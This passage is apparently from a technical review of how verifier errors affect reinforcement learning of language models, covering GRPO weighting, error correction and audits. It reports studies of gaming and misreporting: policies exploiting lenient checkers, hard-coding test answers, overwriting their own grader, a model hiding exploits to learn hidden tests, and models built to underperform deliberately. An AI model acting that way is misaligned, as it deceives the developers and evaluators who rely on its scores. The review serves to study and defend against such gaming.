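Random false acceptances weaken GRPO's learning most on hard prompts. They make the checker's verdicts vary more, so GRPO divides the small difference between correct and wrong answers by a larger number. False rejections have almost no such effect on hard prompts.

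The average update points in the right direction whenever $1-f-r$ is positive, and in several experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review, training tolerated high error rates. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although by the formula it should only have learned more slowly. In another study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

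### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the rate $f$ at which the checker accepts wrong answers and the rate $r$ at which it rejects correct ones, replacing each verdict $v$ (1 for accept, 0 for reject) with $(v-f)/(1-f-r)$ gives a score that equals the true correctness on average. With $f$ = 0.1 and $r$ = 0.2, an accepted answer scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Wrong answers then average 0 and correct ones average 1.

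GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of true correctness instead. Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, which does not have this problem. The table gives accuracy in percent with artificial errors. The first three rows use GSM8K and the last two use MATH, which is harder.

| Model | $f$, $r$ | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
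|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The same error rates lowered one model's accuracy by 0.2 points and another's by 27, so the factor $1-f-r$ alone does not determine the drop. Gupta and Joshi point out that the experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of policy updates, and that restoring it raised accuracy by about 6 points in a short test with uncorrected errors.

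Removing the effect of errors also can't explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected errors than with no errors. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO divides every advantage by the same number, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This may account for part of the gains.

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained against real reward models, which score answers without a stored solution. They estimated that one of them accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. They made the wrong answers for this estimate by altering numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be more convincing, which would raise $f$, and on a hard problem even a small increase matters a lot. They leave error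 rates that vary with difficulty to future work.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) estimates how often the checker rejects correct answers by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier during training. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when a checker rejected answers because of their format. Rechecking rejected answers does not measure how often the checker accepts wrong ones.

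### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

Now suppose that the 2% of wrong answers that the verifier accepts all use the same stock phrase, and that the verifier always accepts this phrase. Each of these answers gets the same reward as a correct one, and on a problem with a 1% success rate they are about twice as common as correct answers. Averaging over many updates no longer helps, because the verifier makes the same error every time.

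Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for the competition between two accepted answers. For a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, if $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the answers' probabilities and $V$ is the pass rate, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} \;\propto\; (1-V)(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

Training widens the gap in probability between the likelier answer and the others. The likelier answer is usually correct on a problem that the policy solves half the time, but on a hard problem it can be a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

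Experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review show that the effect of a checker's error on accuracy depends heavily on whether the policy finds it. In one study of arithmetic tasks, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker accepted answers with a "python" trigger, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger's advantage over other answers was too small. However, that advantage grows with difficulty. On a prompt where only 3% of answers pass, a trigger that works half the time is far better than average.

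Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar weakness in a checker that makes no random errors. The task is to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. Some models listed each train's label instead of finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. Helff and colleagues found the shortcut in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers, such as GPT-5, but not in models without such training, such as GPT-4.5. Those models differ in other ways too, but the review reports that measured reward also diverged from true reward during training, starting at about step 250.

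Training with a checker that accepts wrong answers does not always make those answers more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared training on weak software tests with training on stricter ones. It reports that the weak tests raised training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The share of accepted wrong programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

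### Mistakes shared across prompts

Li and colleagues suggest a reason for these conflicting results. They trained a small network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer for each problem. They kept the false acceptance rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, this share fell to 2.5% after training, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share rose to an average of 16.0%, with a range of 2% to 56% across ten runs, and true accuracy was 84.0%. The difference was clearer with GRPO's sampled groups, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose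 by 66 with the same one.

This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. Training on a problem whose verifier accepts "37" makes the network more likely to write 37 on every problem, and training on each problem whose verifier rejects it makes the network less likely to. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

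Under simplifying assumptions, the net effect across problems is to push the network towards a wrong answer when the share of problems that accept it is larger than the average pass rate. The share is weighted towards problems on which the network already produces that answer. If the weighted share is 20%, the wrong answer would become more common at an average pass rate of 10% and less common at 60%. If this carries over to language models, training only on hard problems would let more wrong answers spread, because the pass rate is lower. The formula covers only one of several influences on the network, and with large training steps even wrong answers that passed on a single problem spread.

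The experiment also shows that counting errors is a poor way to choose which ones to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the wrong answer shared by all problems led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered wrong answers led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

### Generous checkers for open-ended answers

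Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task in which a model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The model has to name the features of the request that decided the outcome. The rules cover only 124,416 situations, so a program can compute exactly which features mattered.

The same 4-billion-parameter model was trained against the exact score and against faulty versions of it. With the exact score, true quality rose from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. One faulty version checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so naming extra ones never lowered the score. The model learned to name more features, and in one run the faulty score reached 0.94 while true quality fell to 0.67.

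Random errors could do as much damage. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, true quality ended at 0.68 and 0.65 in two runs, although at that rate about 80% of answers contain a misreading. To compare the verifiers, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each ranked a worse answer above a better one, counting only steps with a learning signal. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. In a second software implementation, the generous verifier again lowered true quality in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.2 in the first.

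*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as verifiers that check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. A separate panel of three stronger models judges the same criteria but doesn't affect the training. On medical answers before training, false acceptances made up 10.3% of a weak verifier's judgements and 4.8% of a strong one's.

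They then looked at the criteria that, according to the verifier, the policy had started to satisfy since the previous checkpoint. The table shows the share of these that the whole panel rejected.

| Verifier | Medical answers | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

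These shares are much higher than the overall error rates. The base-rate calculation partly explains the gap, since a criterion can be newly satisfied only if the policy failed it before. On an outside medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

### Are hard problems more exposed?

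Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived when wrong answers take over. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let $g_C$, $g_W$ and $g_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of producing a correct, an accepted wrong and a rejected answer. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, $q$ grows whenever

$$(g_W-g_C)\cdot(g_C-g_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert g_W-g_C\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

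The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so wrong answers can reinforce their own growth.

In a simple simulated task, correctness improved when $q$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, started at 10%. It rose and then fell when $q$ started at 30%, and fell throughout the recorded training when $q$ started at 50%. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, these starting values correspond to true success rates of about 15%, 4.5% and 2%. This suggests that the same verifier could be safe on moderately difficult problems and harmful on very hard ones.

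Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts to do so failed, and it returned to honest solutions. Later attempts succeeded, most easily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

None of these studies varied both the weight on hard prompts and the false acceptance rate in the same experiment, and we found no other published experiment that did. The claim that difficulty weighting makes false acceptances more harmful is therefore an inference. It is strongest when the policy can repeat the error on many prompts. It is weaker for random errors, which mostly slow learning, and for policies too weak to find the exploit. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' comparisons, the generous verifier did clear damage only when the model had received more prior training.

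### Auditing accepted answers

Reweighting examples cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones the checker accepts, because both get the same verdict. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record, including every answer, verdict and gradient, would be the same whether or not the accepted answers were correct. A method that uses only this record therefore can't guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without also risking the loss of correct ones.

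Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to check whether they are really correct. The method then computes the direction of parameter change that makes the audited wrong answers less likely, removes the part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. If acceptance grows as before while accepted wrong answers become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

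The experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

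This was an easy case for partial auditing because copying the hint was the intended exploit on every prompt, so auditing one copied answer helped suppress the others. Scattered mistakes would need more audits. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted wrong answer the policy produces.

Audits may find errors more often on hard prompts. With $f$ = 2% and a true success rate of 1%, a group of 16 answers contains an accepted one only about 40% of the time, and two out of three accepted answers are wrong. At a success rate of 50%, a group has about eight accepted answers and only one in 51 is wrong. Moya and colleagues gave every accepted answer the same chance of an audit, so their experiment does not test whether concentrating audits on hard prompts works better. Auditors are also most likely to make mistakes on hard problems, and Moya and colleagues note that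 inaccurate audits weaken the correction.

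## Does upweighting failures correct a gamed error signal or hide it?

Unlike a wrong label, which stays the same during training, a pass rate depends on the policy's own answers. The pass rate sets the prompt's weight, the weight affects how the policy changes, and the changed policy produces the next pass rate. If some answers pass without solving the task, this loop can lower the weight of a task the policy still can't do.

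Let $s$ be the share of answers that truly solve a task and $h$ the share that pass without solving it. The measured pass rate is then

$$p = s + h$$

A rule that upweights failures weights each task by its measured failure rate, $1-p$, rather than its true failure rate, $1-s$. Suppose the true success rate $s$ stays at 10% while the rate of gamed passes $h$ grows from zero to 85%. The task's weight falls from 0.90 to 0.05, although the policy still fails nine times out of ten.

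GRPO's weight, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, rises from 0.30 to 0.50 as the pass rate $p$ climbs to one half, when four out of five accepted answers are gamed. It then drops to 0.22 at a pass rate of 95%, and would reach zero if every answer passed. GRPO therefore gives the task the most weight while the exploit is spreading, and little or none once the exploit has taken over.

Keeping the weight high would not help, because the verdicts determine which answers training reinforces, and the weight determines only how strongly. If the weight were 0.90 instead of 0.05, each update would reinforce the gamed answers 18 times as strongly. Upweighting failures therefore can't correct a gamed error signal, and it tends to hide the gaming, because a successfully gamed task looks finished.

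### When a bad answer scores well

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored 20% higher on average than human players. A procedure that used low scores to identify games the agent still had to learn would have skipped this one.

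A checker can miss failures even at the start of training. Arunkumar and colleagues tested verifiers including one that checked only whether an explanation reached the right decision. Its score reached the maximum immediately because both faithful and unfaithful explanations contain the right decision word. Weights based on that score would have been close to zero throughout training, however poor the explanations were.

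Lucky guesses lower the measured error too. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that gives full weight only to problems of medium difficulty, notes that models can reach correct multiple-choice answers through flawed reasoning. A policy that guesses at random among four options passes 25% of the time. GRPO then gives the question 87% of the maximum weight, as if it were moderately difficult, although the policy may be unable to solve it.

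Many training procedures remove apparently solved prompts to save computation. In *SRPO* (2025), nearly half of the groups in each batch had identical rewards. The method excludes prompts on which every answer passed but keeps those on which every answer failed, because the policy may solve them later. This is sensible if the verifier is reliable, but if the verifier can be gamed, the method removes the prompts on which the exploit always works and keeps those on which the policy has not found it yet.

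Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how the choice and order of prompts affects gaming, using 325 training runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes: the policy could write its own tests, or it could hard-code the answers to tests it had seen. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where at least half of the answers used the loophole. Hacking started earlier when the policy trained on easy problems first than with many other orders. They suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

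Upweighting failures produces a similar easy-to-hard order, because the weight moves to harder prompts as the policy learns the easy ones. It might therefore also make gaming start earlier, but Deng and colleagues varied the order of prompts and did not test loss-based weights.

Sampling more answers per prompt also made the onset earlier. If the policy tries an exploit in one answer out of 200, a group of 16 contains it at least once 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does 27% of the time. Extra samples help a policy find rare exploits in the same way that they help it find rare legitimate solutions to hard problems.

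Deng and colleagues also trained a simulator on a few small runs and used it to choose four prompt orders designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four simpler ones. The delay gives a developer more useful training before gaming takes over, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

### When the model does worse than it could

A measured error rate can also be too high. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), an answer to a school mathematics problem had to be correct and appear inside a box to pass. The original model boxed 42% of its answers and met both conditions 30% of the time. After training, it boxed 98% and met both conditions 65% of the time. About 72% of the boxed answers were correct before training and 66% after, so much of the original 70% error rate came from the format rather than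 the mathematics.

Supervised training corrects such errors well if the recorded answer is right. Minimizing cross-entropy raises the probability of that answer regardless of why it was low, and a larger weight strengthens the effect. As the probability rises, the loss and the weight both fall.

Group-based reinforcement learning has no recorded answer to train towards. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 60% of serious attempts, but makes a serious attempt only 1% of the time. Then 0.6% of its answers succeed, and 91% of groups of 16 answers contain no success. With GRPO, the policy gets no training signal from those groups. Linear-R can only make the sampled failures less likely, which doesn't indicate which answers should become more likely.

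*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that models built to underperform deliberately could do so throughout reinforcement learning, and that supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their performance.

When every answer in a group fails, *GDEPO* (2026) keeps sampling until one passes or it reaches a limit. This helps if the verifier is reliable. But if the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, a policy that can never solve the problem still has a 73% chance of having at least one of 64 answers accepted, so sampling until one passes mostly finds the verifier's mistakes.

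### How the weighting rules respond

The table compares how the main families of rules respond when a bad answer scores well (first response column) and when the model could do better than its score suggests (second).

| Rule | Measured error too low | Measured error too high |
|---|---|---|
| Upweight failures | The example loses weight and may drop out | Supervised training pushes harder towards the recorded answer; GRPO gets no signal if every answer fails |
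| Discard high losses | The example stays in training, so a gamed answer keeps getting reinforced while verdicts still differ | The example drops out, and the model doesn't learn to do better |
| Reducible loss | The example drops out, because the current loss is already low | The example gains weight if the reference model does well on it |
| Medium-difficulty weighting | The weight rises until half the answers pass, then falls to zero | The weight falls to zero as the pass rate does |

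None of the four rules gives a fully gamed task more of the right kind of training. The rules differ more when the error is too high. Reducible loss can find examples with this problem, but only if the reference model doesn't underperform in the same way. If the reference model is a recent copy of the current one, both losses are high, so the difference between them, which is the reducible loss, is close to zero.

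Discarding high-loss examples protects a model from wrong labels but also removes examples on which it could easily improve. Suppose 40 examples have equally high losses, 25 because their labels are wrong and 15 because the model underperforms. Discarding all 40 loses the 15 useful ones. Upweighting all 40 gives 62.5% of the extra weight to wrong labels, so it helps overall only if the benefit of upweighting a useful example is more than about 1.7 times the harm of upweighting a mislabeled one.

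The choice also affects what a developer can find out later. Discarded examples get no training, so their losses tend to stay high and the rule keeps discarding them. If a developer instead upweighted all 40 for a short time, the losses caused by underperformance might fall quickly while the losses on most of the mislabeled examples stayed high. The developer could then discard the examples whose losses were still high. This would also discard correct answers that the model learns slowly, and none of the papers discussed here tests the method on examples with inflated errors.

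### METR's three estimates for one model

How evaluators treat gaming can greatly change a model's score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

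METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Anyone setting training weights faces the same choice. Counting cheating as success makes the affected tasks look solved, so a rule that upweights failures would neglect them. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so a filter that removes suspicious answers may remove most of the evidence about difficult problems. Counting cheating as failure keeps the tasks upweighted but can make the measured error too high, because the model might have solved some of them honestly.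 The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having detected the cheating.

### Sampling floors and weight caps

A sampling floor keeps every example in training with at least a small probability. If $q_i$ is the probability that a weighting rule gives to example $i$, the procedure draws the example with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)\,q_i + \frac{\epsilon}{N}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of all draws are uniform. In a run with 10,000 prompts and 32,000 draws, each prompt gets at least 0.32 draws on average, so it has at least a 27% chance of being drawn at all.

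The technical report for the language model *MiMo* (2025) provides some evidence for floors. In preliminary studies, removing the problems the policy always solved made its updates much less stable. The developers instead kept those problems in a separate pool and drew from it with 10% probability, which stabilised training. The report doesn't address gaming, so this is evidence only that a floor helps when the verdicts are right.

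Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, chose problems by $p(1-p)$, retested a few solved and unsolved ones every ten steps, and drew an eighth of the batches uniformly. Over 250 steps, this method beat uniform sampling at almost every evaluation on two mathematics benchmarks. However, Fatemi calls the experiment a proof of concept and did not test the safeguards separately.

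The uniform batches also left out the problems that the policy always solved or always failed. Retesting covered one solved problem every ten steps, so at most 25 during the run, compared with 1,000 regular draws. If the policy still passed a retested problem every time, it didn't train on it. Retesting can reveal forgetting, but the policy would also pass the retest on a problem it had gamed, because the verifier is the same.

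*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to use visual tools, has a similar gap. It sets minimum sampling probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% for four categories of question. A fifth category, of "saturated" questions, has no minimum, and the other four start with all of the sampling probability. A minimum meant to protect against gaming would also have to cover questions that appear solved.

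Even a floor that covers these prompts can make gaming worse. If 15 of 16 answers to a prompt pass by using an exploit and the last is an honest attempt that fails, GRPO strongly discourages the honest attempt. Returning the prompt to training then teaches the policy to use the exploit every time. The floor helps against gaming mainly by producing fresh answers for someone to check.

Weight caps, which limit the influence of wrong labels in boosting, help even less here. They stop training from concentrating too heavily on the prompts that still fail, but put no lower limit on the weight of a gamed prompt.

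### A separate scorer for the weights

A second scorer can reveal gaming that the training verifier misses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on answers that a judge model scored against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also scored the models' answers. The training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's had peaked, and this divergence showed when to stop trusting the training judge.

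The paper's remedy was to hide a random 30% or 50% of the criteria during training, with the same criteria hidden for every answer in a group. This reduced gaming in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with no measurable drop in performance on the training domain. Reweighting instead of hiding criteria did worse than leaving training unchanged.

The second scorer should not become the reward. In *VeriGate* (2026), a policy was trained directly on scores from a model that judges each reasoning step. Those scores rose quickly, but the share of correct final answers hardly changed. Using the second scorer to weight individual answers carries a similar risk, because answers with larger weights get more reinforcement and the policy can learn to produce answers that the scorer weights heavily. A single weight for the whole prompt avoids this because it multiplies every answer's advantage by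 the same number.

But a weight for the whole prompt can't change which answers get reinforced. If the second scorer marks only 10% of answers correct on a prompt where the verifier accepts 95%, raising the prompt's weight would strengthen the exploit. The developer should instead correct the verdicts, or remove the prompt until someone repairs the verifier.

*GradAlign* (2026) selects training problems whose gradients agree with the gradient on a separate set of validation problems. It identifies unreliable rewards as a case where selecting problems by accuracy fails. It resamples the validation answers in every selection round so that the comparison reflects the current policy. This method could exclude some gamed problems, because reinforcing an exploit does not necessarily improve the validation answers. But if the validation verifier has the same loophole, the gradients would agree and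 the method could favour the gamed problems.

A separate scorer also becomes harder to test as the policy improves. Cieślak and Łubiński measured how well a scorer for the boxed format separated fully successful answers from all failures, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. As the policy learned the format, this measure fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although the scorer could still tell boxed from unboxed answers with 99.5% accuracy. The measure fell because most of the remaining failures were well-formatted answers with the wrong number. The share of failures with the right format, $q$, rose from 16% to 96%, and even a perfect format scorer gets only $1-q/2$.

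A developer who sees the falling score might retrain the scorer on the policy's latest answers, which contain few format failures. In Cieślak and Łubiński's tests on an ECG benchmark, retraining on the overall outcome made the scorer worse on answers that didn't come from the current policy, and more of the selected answers violated the constraint. Keeping the older failures in the training data prevented this. It makes sense to keep examples of known exploits too, because they can disappear from recent answers and return when the prompts or the policy change.

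### Audits that include apparent successes

Audits of failures mainly find correct answers that the checker rejected. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined problems that its model often failed, so it could more easily find tests that rejected correct code than tests that accepted wrong code. To find gaming, an audit has to sample accepted answers from all prompts, including prompts whose weight has fallen to zero.

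*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. Another model had written the verifiers, so one of the paper's authors independently judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected answers. The audit traced no case to a faulty verifier and found no evidence of reward hacking. Even if all 101 accepted answers were correct, up to about 3% of accepted answers overall could still be false (at 95% confidence), and the share could be higher on the hardest theorems.

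Audit size matters most when gaming is rare. If one accepted answer in 100 is gamed, auditing 100 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one gamed answer, and auditing 300 gives a 95% chance. Audits can take a lot of expert work. For *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), ten experts reviewed each of 2,000 answers, looking for correct final answers with faulty reasoning.

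Spot checks have caught gaming during training. *KnowRL* (2025) rewarded a model for consensus in its judgments of whether it could do tasks it had generated. Checks between rounds showed the model was producing tasks that were too simple or too complex, with certain keywords that made agreement more likely. The developers then removed tasks with those keywords, along with tasks that had a high loss under the original model. The second filter removes garbled tasks, but it could also remove unusual ones that would have been useful.

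Developers can also test a verifier before training starts. For 60 situations, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations that ranged from faithful ones to ones with padding or only irrelevant features, then compared each verifier's scores with the exact scores. Such a test doesn't depend on what the policy produces, so it still works after the policy has stopped making a particular mistake. However, it covers only the faults its designers thought of, whereas audits of the policy's accepted answers can find exploits that nobody expected.
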